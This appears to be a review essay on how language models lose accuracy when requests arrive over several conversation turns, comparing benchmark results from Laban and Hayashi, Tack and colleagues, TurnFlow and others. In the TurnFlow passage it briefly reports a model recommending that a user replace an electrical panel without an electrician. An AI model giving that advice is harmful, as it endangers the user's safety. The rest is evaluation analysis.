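CONCAT scores averaged about 95% of FULL scores, so rewording explains little of the drop. The 80% rule raises this figure because it had already removed the tasks where rewording lowered scores the most. The smallest models lost the most from rewording alone, between 8% and 14%.

In Laban and Hayashi's table, 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task show a lower score in conversation (SHARDED) than in one message (FULL). The exception is Cohere's Command A, which scored 27.9 on captions in conversation and 27.7 in one message. Laban and Hayashi nevertheless write that every model did worse on every task.

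Splitting a task across several messages hurt performance most on SQL. Yet the models that Tummalapenta and Addanki tested answered 76% to 90% of history-dependent database questions correctly when given the previous two turns. Different models and databases may explain part of the contrast, but their models also received a correct list of the facts they needed, and each message asked a new question with its own answer. In the sharded tasks, the model has to build one query from fragments.

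Models with higher single-turn scores did not keep a larger share of their performance in conversation. GPT-4.1 kept 62% of its FULL performance and Llama 3.1 8B kept 63%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61%. Single-turn scores still had some predictive value, since the three models with the highest FULL averages (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) also had the three highest SHARDED averages. Rankings on a single task could change a lot. On tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third of the 15 models when the task came in one message, with 97.8, and twelfth when it was spread over several, with 36.3.

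Aptitude fell by 16% on average, from about 76 points to 65, and unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. The 10th percentile, which represents a bad run, therefore fell from about 53 to 15. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models lose reliability much more than ability. Many of the failures were indeed not inevitable, since the same model solved the same problem in another run. But on the pass-or-fail tasks, aptitude can hardly fall until a model fails nearly every time, so a 16% drop is more serious than they suggest.

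Models also differed less in unreliability when the task was spread over several messages. With the whole task in one message, unreliability ranged from 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 49 for Llama 3.1 8B, while in conversation it was between 44 and 63 for all 15 models. A model's consistency on a single-turn benchmark was therefore a poor predictor of its consistency in these conversations.

### Why people quote the drop as 25 points, 35% or 39%

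The 39% drop comes from averaging the share of its FULL score that each model kept on each task. GPT-4o, for example, kept 69% on Python, 45% on SQL, 68% on tool calls, 49% on captions, 72% on mathematics and 44% on summaries. Its average is 58%, a drop of 42%, while the average for all 15 models is 61%, a drop of 39%. Averaging these percentages gives each task equal weight whatever its scale, so GPT-4o's fall from 23.9 to 10.6 on summaries counts slightly more than its fall from 93.6 to 42.3 on SQL.

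The 25-point figure comes from the paper's introduction, where Laban and Hayashi write that performance fell from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative drop of 28%. Those two levels don't match their table, where the averages over all models and tasks are about 66 and 39. The size of the drop is about right, though, since those averages differ by 26 points. Measured against CONCAT, the drop is 24 points.

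In the May 2025 preprint, the caption of the first figure gives 35%, but the abstract gives 39%. Laban and Hayashi changed the caption to 39% for the conference version, so 35% is out of date.

### Two messages and less randomness

One objection is that nobody reveals a request in such tiny steps. Laban and Hayashi took 31 tasks, each split into eight pieces, and merged the pieces into seven, six and so on down to one. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all the versions.

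Much of the decline appeared when a task was split into just two messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two, as its aptitude fell from 100 to 87 and its 10th percentile score from 81 to 38. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 to 45, and its aptitude fell from 90 to 68. GPT-4o's unreliability reached 71 with eight messages, so Laban and Hayashi go too far in concluding that the number of steps makes little difference once there are at least two. They note that these tasks have eight pieces and are more complex than their usual tasks, which have three to five, and that this may be why the first split lowered performance so much. Splitting a simple request into two messages may well have a smaller effect.

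Reducing randomness did not make models reliable in conversation. At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely next token every time. In a smaller test with 40 tasks and 20 runs of each, this setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points in the FULL condition, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversation. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability in conversation did not fall at all. Models are not perfectly repeatable even at temperature zero, and a small difference in an early reply can change what the user says next and everything after it.

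Part of the reported unreliability comes from the simulated user. In FULL, all runs of a task start from the same prompt, but in SHARDED the simulator may change the wording and order of the pieces from run to run. When Laban and Hayashi also set the simulator's temperature to zero, unreliability was about 30 points for both tested models, compared with 41.0 for GPT-4o and 49.8 for GPT-4o-mini at the default temperatures. That is still far above the 3 to 7 points that the same models showed when they received the task in one message.

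### How much restating recovers

Laban and Hayashi tested the two restating conditions with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

RECAP, which adds a final message repeating everything, recovered 52% of the difference between FULL and SHARDED for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o-mini. SNOWBALL, which repeats the earlier details at every turn, recovered 18% and 31%. (The paper puts SNOWBALL's benefit at 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o.) RECAP worked better but is hard to use in practice, because it isn't known in advance which message will be the user's last.

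The comparison between RECAP and CONCAT gives the best evidence about the cause. In both, the last message contains the whole request, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower on RECAP and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. Having to collect facts from several messages cannot explain this gap. The obvious difference is that in RECAP the model also sees the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers, and Laban and Hayashi suspect that models rely on those answers too much.

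However, RECAP and CONCAT also differ in two smaller ways. RECAP repeats the simulator's wording, including any details the simulator garbled, while CONCAT uses the pieces that the researchers checked. The RECAP message also includes a statement that the model's previous solutions were wrong, which could help by ruling out an answer or could push the model away from a part that was right. A cleaner test would use the same final message, with no verdict on earlier answers, both at the end of the conversation and in a new one.

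Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary. The CONCAT scores support starting again with a complete request, but they don't measure whether an already confused model can write an accurate summary.

### Does the design exaggerate the gap?

The scoring rule favours the model in SHARDED conversations. If a task is split into five pieces, the model gets up to five attempts and the best one counts, whereas in FULL and CONCAT it gets only one. A lucky guess made before the user has given all the details earns full marks, as does an answer the model remembers from its training data. If only the last answer counted, the SHARDED scores could not be higher and would probably be lower.

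But each answer also has to be complete in itself, which may be too strict for tool calls. In one of these tasks, the user wants 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, and the reference answer contains both calls. If a model made the first call as soon as it learned how long to play Taylor Swift, and the second a turn later, the scoring program would treat these as two incomplete answers, although the user might hear the right music. Laban and Hayashi do not report how often this happened. It could explain part of the 39-point gap on tool calls, and perhaps why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so badly on them.

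In mathematics, by contrast, any user would recognize the failure, as one transcript shows. The user asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, and over six turns reveals that he made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and how many calories each contains. Before the user gave any of these details, Llama 3.1 8B invented four other pastries and counted their calories. It later correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but never added them to get 85,000.

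The simulated user is also unusual. Its instructions describe someone lazy and in a hurry who volunteers as little as possible and never asks a question. When the model gives a wrong answer, this user normally just supplies the next detail, and Laban and Hayashi saw it correct the model only occasionally. A real person might object, or might notice the misunderstanding and explain the whole request again.

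Outright simulator errors are too rare to matter much. When the researchers themselves checked conversations by hand, the simulator had revealed exactly one piece in 96% of its messages, and about 98% of the conversations were valid overall. Even several times as many errors would not produce a gap of 24 points. The effect of variation in the simulator's wording is harder to judge. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) applies the same design to systems that search documents before they answer, again with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and lists five versions of a single clue from 15 conversations. CONCAT can't control for this variation because it contains only the researchers' original wording.

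The opening message is often impossible to answer. For example, nobody can say how long Jay needs without knowing how fast he works. The tested model also gets no warning that more details will follow, so a tendency to answer too early lowers scores more here than in a conversation that opens with a nearly complete request. Laban and Hayashi tested whether a warning would help by telling GPT-4o in its system prompt that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification. Its average on the four pass-or-fail tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with a gain of nearly 7 points on Python and a loss of 6 on tool calls. One mild sentence is a weak test, but the result suggests that the lack of warning is not the main problem.

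Incomplete requests are common, though ones this extreme may not be. Laban and Hayashi cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues, who paid people to ask a model benchmark questions through a chat window. The participants gave the model the whole question only 34% of the time.

Laban and Hayashi believe their results underestimate the problem in real use, because their simulated user eventually supplies every detail and never changes the goal. This is reasonable for users who leave out details or change their goal. The loss could be smaller for users who begin with most of the request and object to wrong answers, and the experiment can't show which kind of user is more common. It does show that when the details came gradually, these models often failed tasks they could do from a single message, and that most of the loss came from spreading the details over several messages.

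### Newer models

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations. In early 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the six tasks with newer models and that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Results improved most on Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. According to the article, Laban suspects that losses in real use could be larger, because the simulated users were so simple.

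The improvement from 39% to 33% may be slightly smaller than it looks. The Decoder describes the new figure as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT, while the original 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. With the original average scores, the drop is about 40% against FULL and 38% against CONCAT, so the change of baseline could account for about 2 of the 6 percentage points. The headline also gives the drop as "up to" 33%, which suggests a worst case, but the article compares it with the earlier average.

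The article gives no scores for individual models in the re-run. The conference version of the paper covers only the original 15 models, and Microsoft's project page still gives 39%. The re-run is therefore good evidence that the problem outlasted one generation of models, but weak evidence of how fast it is shrinking.

Other researchers have since used the same design. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compares FULL and SHARDED on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. It uses 627 tasks, which equals the sum of the task counts in Laban and Hayashi's appendix. It measures the drop in points, weights each kind of task equally, and estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks. The original table has no such estimates, so small differences between its models deserve little weight.

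Newer models have also been given a harder version of the test. In a sharded task, the user only adds details. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) argue in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* that this leaves out users who revise a detail or switch to another task.

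## When the user changes the request midway

Tack and colleagues turned single-turn benchmark tasks into conversations in which the user also revises details and switches tasks. A program can still check the final answer.

### Building a conversation backwards from its last message

Tack and colleagues split a request into a function, which is what the user wants done, and arguments, which are the details. If someone wants a vegan restaurant in New York, the function is finding a restaurant, and the arguments are the diet and the city. At turn t, the request is

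I_t = (f_t, C_t, R_t, y_t),

where f_t is the function, C_t is the set of arguments with their current values, R_t is the part of C_t that the user has mentioned so far, and y_t is the correct answer. The user can then make three kinds of change.

- Reveal: the user mentions a detail that applied all along, such as being vegan. Only R grows.
- Revise: the user replaces a detail already given, such as New York with Brooklyn, so C changes.
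- Switch: the user asks for something else, such as booking a table, and f changes. Some of the details carry over.

Normally, every new request would need its own answer key. Tack and colleagues avoid this by making the last request identical to a benchmark task and inventing the turns that lead up to it. One of their tasks, from the database benchmark BIRD-SQL, asks how many female customers born before 1950 in the Sokolov district opened accounts. GPT-5.1 invents a wrong value for the user to correct later, and an earlier task that shares details with the real one. Their rules would allow this conversation:

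| Turn | What the user does | Request that now holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the conversation | List account holders born before 1960 |
| 2 | Reveals the sex | List women born before 1960 |
| 3 | Revises the year | List women born before 1950 |
| 4 | Reveals the district | List women born before 1950 in Sokolov |
| 5 | Switches from a list to a count | Count women born before 1950 in Sokolov |

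In the paper's version, the user switches the request by saying, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." This message mentions none of the three conditions, but a correct query needs all of them, with 1950 rather than 1960. Since the request now matches the original task, BIRD-SQL's checker can grade the query.

The checker grades only this last answer. In most of the tests, the user's messages are fixed in advance, with stock openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that", so the user never reacts to a mistake. The exception is a set of search questions, where a language model rewrites the messages to sound more natural.

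GPT-5.1 also checked the tasks. It rejected a task if splitting it into a function and arguments changed the answer, and it rejected an invented earlier task if the extra details would affect the final task. Tack and colleagues report no human check of the finished conversations.

### How far the scores fell

In the main experiment, each kind of change occurs twice, for up to seven turns. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original task and then in conversation. BrowseComp+ consists of research questions that require searching a document collection. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real bug reports from Python projects, and the projects' own tests determine whether the model's fix works.

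| Model | GSM8K (200 tasks) | BIRD-SQL (100) | BrowseComp+ (100) | SWE-Bench Verified (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
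| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

All nine models did worse in conversation on the first three benchmarks. The average drop was 18 points on GSM8K, 9 on BIRD-SQL and 12 on BrowseComp+. On GSM8K, GPT-5.5 went from 198 correct answers to 161, which is far too large a difference to be chance.

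The coding results are much less certain, because each task counts for two percentage points. GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by one task. When the user only revised details, GPT-5.5 scored 90%, two tasks more than on the original versions.

The three scores of zero are probably weak evidence of how well those models understood the request. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn and timed out. Fewer than 4% of the calls ran code or made edits, and the rest searched through files. Tack and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 a limit of 200 calls because these two reached the limit more readily, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost no points with the higher limit. The zeros show that an agent can fail completely under a fixed limit, but a higher one might have produced very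 different scores. The other six models lost about 9 points on average, or four tasks.

The GSM8K results are also odd because Gemini 3.1 Pro and three generations of GPT all scored between 80.5% and 83%, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. These models may share a weakness, but some conversations may also end in a request that is unclear or labeled with the wrong answer, which would lower every model's score by the same amount.

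A small training experiment shows that at least part of the loss is avoidable. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on conversations of this kind for fewer than 50 steps. Its accuracy on these conversations rose from 64% to 76%, while its single-turn accuracy went from 94% to 95%. But the strongest models level off above 76%, so faulty conversations could still explain why they don't score higher.

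These drops are also not strictly multi-turn gaps, because the two versions contain different information. The original task includes only what matters, while the conversation also includes wrong values, corrections and questions the user has moved on from. Tack and colleagues did not test a consolidated prompt containing all of that, which would show how much of the loss comes from the extra information and how much from spreading it over several turns.

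Changes to the request clearly matter more than the number of turns. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% on GSM8K in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. Adding three turns that repeated earlier messages barely moved the score, to 87.5%, whereas adding three turns with further changes lowered it to 82.0%. Repetition might also help a model, though, which could hide a small drop caused by length.

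### Which changes do the damage

Tack and colleagues also tested the changes separately. These are GPT-5.5's scores, with each listed change made twice.

| Changes | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original task) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveal | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revise | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switch | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Revise and switch | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
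| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

On math and database problems, scores fell most when the user switched tasks. GPT-5.5 lost 11.5 points on GSM8K and 15 on BIRD-SQL, and GPT-5.1 lost 11 and 13. Tack and colleagues suggest that a switch requires the model to disregard more of what came before. The model must also decide which of the old details still apply, since a message like "I want the count" doesn't specify this. On GSM8K, models did worse when the user revealed or revised details after a switch than when the conversation ended with the switch.

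More kinds of change did not always mean lower scores. On BIRD-SQL, GPT-5.5 got six more questions out of 100 right with all three kinds than with switches alone.

The 19-point loss from revealing details on BrowseComp+ should also be interpreted with caution. GPT-5.1 lost only 4 points in the same test, and GPT-5.5 lost 8 when the conversation also included revisions and switches. One possible reason is that the models could make up to 50 searches per turn, so a conversation with two reveals (three turns) allowed far fewer searches in total than one with seven.

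GPT-5.1 lost 22 points on SWE-Bench Verified when the user only revealed details, though the limit on tool calls may explain part of that. The losses were much smaller on mathematics and databases, where GPT-5.5 lost 3 and 4 points and GPT-5.1 lost 1 and 0. The older models Laban and Hayashi tested lost 26 points on mathematics and 45 on SQL when the details came gradually. Newer models may have almost stopped struggling with requests that are merely incomplete. But Tack and colleagues' test is also easier, because their user gives at least one detail at the start and the rest in two clearly announced additions, whereas a sharded task opens with only a goal.

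The Decoder reports that newer models still lost 33% on the original sharded tasks, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the easier test. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.1 seem to cope well when a user adds something they forgot, at least on short problems, but they may not cope well when a user gives almost no information at the start.

Reasoning made little difference when the user changed the request. GPT-5.1 scored 82% with reasoning and 83% without it on GSM8K, and 66% with it and 64% without it on BIRD-SQL.

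### Whether the model knows what the user now wants

A model could fail because it loses track of the request, or because it identifies the request correctly but answers it wrong. To distinguish these causes, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 at the end of each turn to state what the user currently wanted, and a judge model compared its statement with the true request. These results can be compared with GPT-5.1's final answers on the same kinds of GSM8K conversation.

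| Change, made twice | Stated the request correctly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 98% | 97.0% |
| Revise | 96% | 96.5% |
| Switch | 82% | 87.0% |

The numbers in the two columns fall together, and after switches GPT-5.1 misstated the request more than enough times to explain its wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the first column seems to cover every turn, while the second covers only the last. The judge can also make mistakes. Still, on these problems, models seem to have much more trouble working out what the user wants than doing the arithmetic.

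Two experiments with GPT-5.5 on BIRD-SQL indicate that the model did not make full use of the conversation history. In one, every message after the first ended with an instruction to list the applicable conditions before answering. This reminder raised accuracy even though it added no information. In the other, each of these messages included an oracle state summary, which repeated the current goal and the latest value of every condition. After task switches, the summary raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, closing two thirds of the gap to the single-turn score of 80%.

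With the summary, the last message contains the whole current request, so the remaining five points can't come from the model failing to work out what the user now wants. Old queries and superseded conditions may still have misled it. The summary's wording may also matter. In the bank example, the summary gives the goal as "Among the account opened, how many customers are there?", and Laban and Hayashi found that rewording alone lowered SQL scores by about 7 points. With 100 questions, the five points could also be due to chance.

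### When the model should object to the latest request

In Tack and colleagues' conversations, the right response is always to do what the user last asked. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes conversations where the right response is to object. In one, a beginner wants a simple Excel tool for tracking inventory, then adds barcode scanning, links to a payment system, several locations and demand forecasting, and finally asks for a timeline to build it all in a couple of months. To pass, the model has to recognise that this has become a large software project and reject the timeline.

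TurnFlow has 490 such scenarios. When the tested model replies, one language model call interprets the reply, fixed rules decide what the simulated user does next, and another call writes the user's message. Another language model then extracts evidence from the final reply, and a program checks that evidence against the scenario's rules for passing. The nine tested models passed between 42.9% and 59.6% of the scenarios.

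To find out how much the conversation itself contributed, Chen and colleagues took conversations that models consistently failed and others that models consistently passed, and put everything the user had said in each one into a single prompt. These reruns used an earlier version of the scenarios and an older set of models than those used for the pass rates in the first column.

| Type of scenario | Average pass rate in conversation | Failed conversations that passed as one prompt | Passed conversations that still passed as one prompt |
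|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of updated constraints | 92.0% | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Satisfying constraints that conflict with a tempting option | 57.4% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Letting a hard rule override a preference | 57.2% | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Objecting when a project outgrows the user's means | 24.6% | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Returning to a doubtful plan before helping to carry it out | 25.0% | 1.6% | 13.6% |

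Consolidation turned half of the 320 failures into passes, so spreading the information over a conversation causes many failures. But the recovery rates don't measure the multi-turn gap, because consolidation also turned some passes into failures. If a model passed 60% of the scenarios about rules and preferences in conversation, consolidation would turn 54.7% of its failures into passes, a gain of 22 points, and 27% of its passes into failures, a loss of 16 points. The multi-turn gap would be about 6 points.

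Unlike the other types, the last type did not improve when the models got one message instead of several. Only 1 of 64 failures became a pass, and 19 of 22 passes became failures, so spreading the request over several turns can't be the main problem here.

In one of these scenarios, a new graduate asks whether a plan to find eight social-media clients in three months is realistic. Later, the graduate says they are about to visit the first shop and asks if there is anything else to consider. OAI-5.5 (presumably OpenAI's GPT-5.5) had questioned the numbers earlier, but then gave tips for the visit and failed the scenario. Kimi-K2.5 told the user to stop and fix the plan, and passed. Some users would prefer the tips. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are policies they wrote, though human reviewers accepted the criteria in 89 of 100 scenarios. Low scores of this kind therefore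 partly reflect how readily a model pushes back.

Whether a model passed depended heavily on the conversation before its last reply. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and had the failing model write only the last reply in the passing model's conversation. It then passed 62.5% of the time. When the passing model instead wrote the last reply in the failing model's conversation, it failed 60.4% of the time. When models continued their own conversations, none of the verdicts changed.

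Asking models to track the request made little difference on average. On 200 scenarios, four models passed 37.2% on average without help, 36.8% when told to keep track of the user's current situation, and 37.7% when they also wrote visible running summaries. OAI-5.5 gained 7 points from its summaries, but the others gained nothing or got worse. The models' own summaries can be wrong, unlike Tack and colleagues' oracle summaries. In one scenario, a model told to keep track treated the user's general liking for do-it-yourself work as a firm rule, and recommended that the user replace an electrical panel without an electrician.

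### Coding and database agents

Changing requests are common in software work, but there is still little evidence about how coding agents handle them. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) turned 11 SWE-Bench Verified tasks into conversations with three simulated users. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved four tasks with the user who makes precise corrections, three with the user who gives vague instructions, and four with the user who changes their mind. It solved three when given the original descriptions in a single prompt.

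The agent broke at least one working test in four or five of the 11 conversations with each simulated user, but in only two of the single-prompt runs. In one task, the agent made a correct one-line fix when given the original description. In conversation, it first made a similar one-line change, but when the vague user asked whether the change covered every case, it rewrote much of the surrounding code and broke ten tests.

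Brehme and colleagues conclude that vague or changing requirements lead to more broken tests, but their counts don't support blaming these in particular. The user who changed their mind had the fewest runs with broken tests (four), and the user who made precise corrections had five. With 11 tasks, most of these differences could be due to chance.

The conversations also gave the agent help that the single prompt did not. The simulated user had seen the reference solution and the agent's code changes, and the precise user told the agent which file to edit and which line to change. The pilot therefore can't show whether conversation makes coding harder. It does suggest that the extra damage is worth measuring, since a test that counts only solved tasks would miss it.

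*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 600 database tasks with two questions each. The first is deliberately ambiguous, so the model has to ask a simulated user what it means. The second changes or extends the request, for example by tightening a filter, asking about another product, or querying a table that the first answer created. With a fixed conversation format, GPT-5 answered 14.5% of the first questions correctly and scored 8.7% on the follow-ups. When it could explore the database freely, the figures were 29.2% and 17.0%.

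Huo and colleagues describe the follow-ups as noticeably harder, probably because of the longer context. GPT-5 correctly answered about 60% of the follow-ups it received in the first version and 58% in the second. All seven models had a higher success rate on the follow-ups they received than on first questions, by 11 to 45 points. These scores don't show whether follow-ups are harder or easier, because models received them only on tasks where they had already answered the first question correctly.

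Most failures seem to have had little to do with changed requests. Huo and colleagues examined 50 failed tasks and attributed over 80% to ambiguities that the model had not cleared up. Tasks contained about four ambiguities on average, but the models asked for clarification only about once per task. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the clarifications that two other models had obtained, its success rate improved significantly. GPT-5 therefore scored low in conversation partly because it didn't ask for missing information, which is a different problem from losing track of information the user has already given.

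## How the model's own earlier replies affect later answers

The application resends the whole conversation with each new user message, so the model's earlier replies become part of its input. In the snowball problem, if the model has already answered "three hours", its input contains that worked solution as well as the information about melting, and it might patch the solution or just repeat it. If it answered even earlier and made up Jay's speed, the input contains both the invented number and the real one.

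In the RECAP results, models did worse on a complete final message after a failed conversation than on an equivalent message by itself, which suggested that their earlier replies could hurt later answers. Researchers have since looked for the cause by reading transcripts and by editing the replies in them, though only editing can show that the replies change the answer.

### Four causes proposed from the transcripts

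Laban and Hayashi looked for patterns in the conversations from their main experiment and proposed four causes: models answer too early, rely too much on their earlier attempts, neglect the middle turns, and write overly long replies.

The analysis of early answers grouped the Python and mathematics conversations by how far into each one the model first attempted a full answer. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted a full answer in the first turn, so few conversations had a later first attempt to compare.

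| Point of first attempt | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when they first attempted an answer in the last fifth of the conversation than when they did so in the first fifth. Scores did not always rise steadily, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 66.4 in the fourth fifth to 50.2 in the last.

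This is only a correlation, because Laban and Hayashi sorted finished conversations and did not make any model wait before answering. Models may answer early on problems that look easier than they are. The rules of the simulation could also produce part of the pattern, since a conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct. If "80–100%" refers to the turns that took place, a correct first attempt always falls in that group, and the earlier groups contain only conversations whose first attempt was wrong.

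Laban and Hayashi infer that models keep building on old attempts instead of discarding wrong assumptions, because answers grew longer during the conversation. On three of the four tasks they measured, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the complete request, but final attempts were 20% to 300% longer. Even correct Python functions averaged 850 characters in conversation, compared with 668 when the task came in one message. However, only unsolved tasks with many pieces reach a fifth attempt, and those may need longer answers anyway.

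In the summary task, models cited documents from the middle turns less often. After eight turns, 20% of citations pointed to documents from the eighth turn, and only 8% each to documents from the second and third. Models also overlook material in the middle of single long documents, so this is better evidence of where in a long input they find information than of how their own replies affect later answers.

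Finally, they ranked the ten runs of each task by the average length of the model's replies. The two runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 across the six tasks, and the two with the longest averaged 35.6. On SQL the scores were 43.8 and 31.3, but on tool calls the runs with the shortest replies scored lower, at 41.5 against 50.8. Comparing runs of the same task rules out difficulty as an explanation. But success could be what keeps the replies short, because a conversation that succeeds early stops before the replies grow longer.

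In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o name the cause of each wrong final answer in conversations of this kind. They included only problems that the tested model solved more than 70% of the time from a single message. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading, and the rest to a new mistake in the last turn. The final reply also tended to resemble the one before it, about equally whether the final answer was right or wrong. Models therefore seem to stick to good and bad replies alike. This evidence, too, comes from a judge's reading of transcripts, so it cannot show what the model would have answered with a different history.

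### The same user messages without the replies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the effect of earlier replies by inserting errors into them and leaving the user's messages unchanged. On a long synthetic task, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models were no more resistant, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a similar tendency to repeat mistakes that the user did not correct, and this tendency gets worse as the conversation grows.

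Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 48 of Laban and Hayashi's sharded mathematics problems twice, once with the full history and once with only the user's messages. Every reply had to end with either a number or a statement that the model needed more information, and only the reply to the last message counted.

| Model | Correct with its replies | Correct without them | Difference |
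|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 (33 of 48) | 0.896 (43 of 48) | 0.208 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.854 (41 of 48) | 0.958 (46 of 48) | 0.104 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 (3 of 48) | 0.354 (17 of 48) | 0.292 |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout could be due to chance, but the differences for the other two models are too large for that. Across the three models, a model solved the problem only without its earlier replies in 34 cases, and only with them in five.

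Without its earlier replies in the conversation, GPT-4o-mini did about as well as in Laban and Hayashi's single-message test, where it scored 88.0 on the larger set that Şenol drew from. Its replies may therefore account for nearly all of the gap between its single-message and multi-turn scores on these problems. Şenol did not run the single-message version, so the comparison is between two studies with different prompts.

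A reply that was correct at the time can still make later answers worse. Mistral-7B tended to fail by asking for more information after the user had supplied everything, apparently repeating what it had correctly said on earlier turns, so answering too early can't be the whole explanation.

Removing the replies also shortens the input and brings the user's messages closer together. Şenol therefore describes his result as the net effect of keeping the replies, which may not be due entirely to their content.

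### Editing past replies

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* separates the effect of what a model's earlier replies say from the effect of their length. The researchers replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", sent the same user messages again, and had the model write a new final answer. In a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and 6.8 with the long one, so the benefit did not come from a shorter history.

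Erasing the models' replies raised the average score only from 55.0 to 57.7 across all 2,973 conversations, which covered five models and the six sharded tasks. The same models had lost about 19 points on average when the tasks came over several turns, so erasing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss, far less than Şenol's results on mathematics might suggest.

The average change was small, but it combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls and fell by 13.3 on Python. Across all tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points while the other four models gained. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

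Some of the gain on tool calls may come from the rule that each answer must be complete. If the first of two calls is no longer in the history, the model has reason to make both calls in the same answer, which then passes. On Python, however, an earlier reply may contain a nearly finished function that needs one small change. The study does not test either explanation.

The researchers then edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the complete request. After each edit, the model rewrote all its later replies. At least one edit improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. On the pass-or-fail tasks, at least one edit turned a failure into a success in 48.4% of conversations. Most individual edits changed nothing, and about 11% lowered the score. Replies near the end of the conversation mattered no more than earlier ones.

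These rates probably exaggerate how often a single bad reply ruins a conversation. The study compares each edited run with the original outcome, not with a rerun of the unedited conversation. Every pass-or-fail conversation in the sample had failed, so its result could only improve, and each conversation got about six edits. If an unedited rerun had a 10% chance of success, six reruns would produce at least one success 47% of the time. Chance clearly plays some part, since only 43 of the 60 highly influential edits that the researchers repeated had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even at a temperature of zero.

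### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

Sharded tasks last only a few turns. For his second experiment, Şenol wrote a program that generates dialogues of 100 turns about a budget, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones. For example, the user might report that warehouse B received 40 crates of a part, then ask in the next message how many it now holds. The program calculates the correct answer at every turn. Şenol also adjusted the difficulty for each model beforehand so that the questions would be neither trivial nor impossible.

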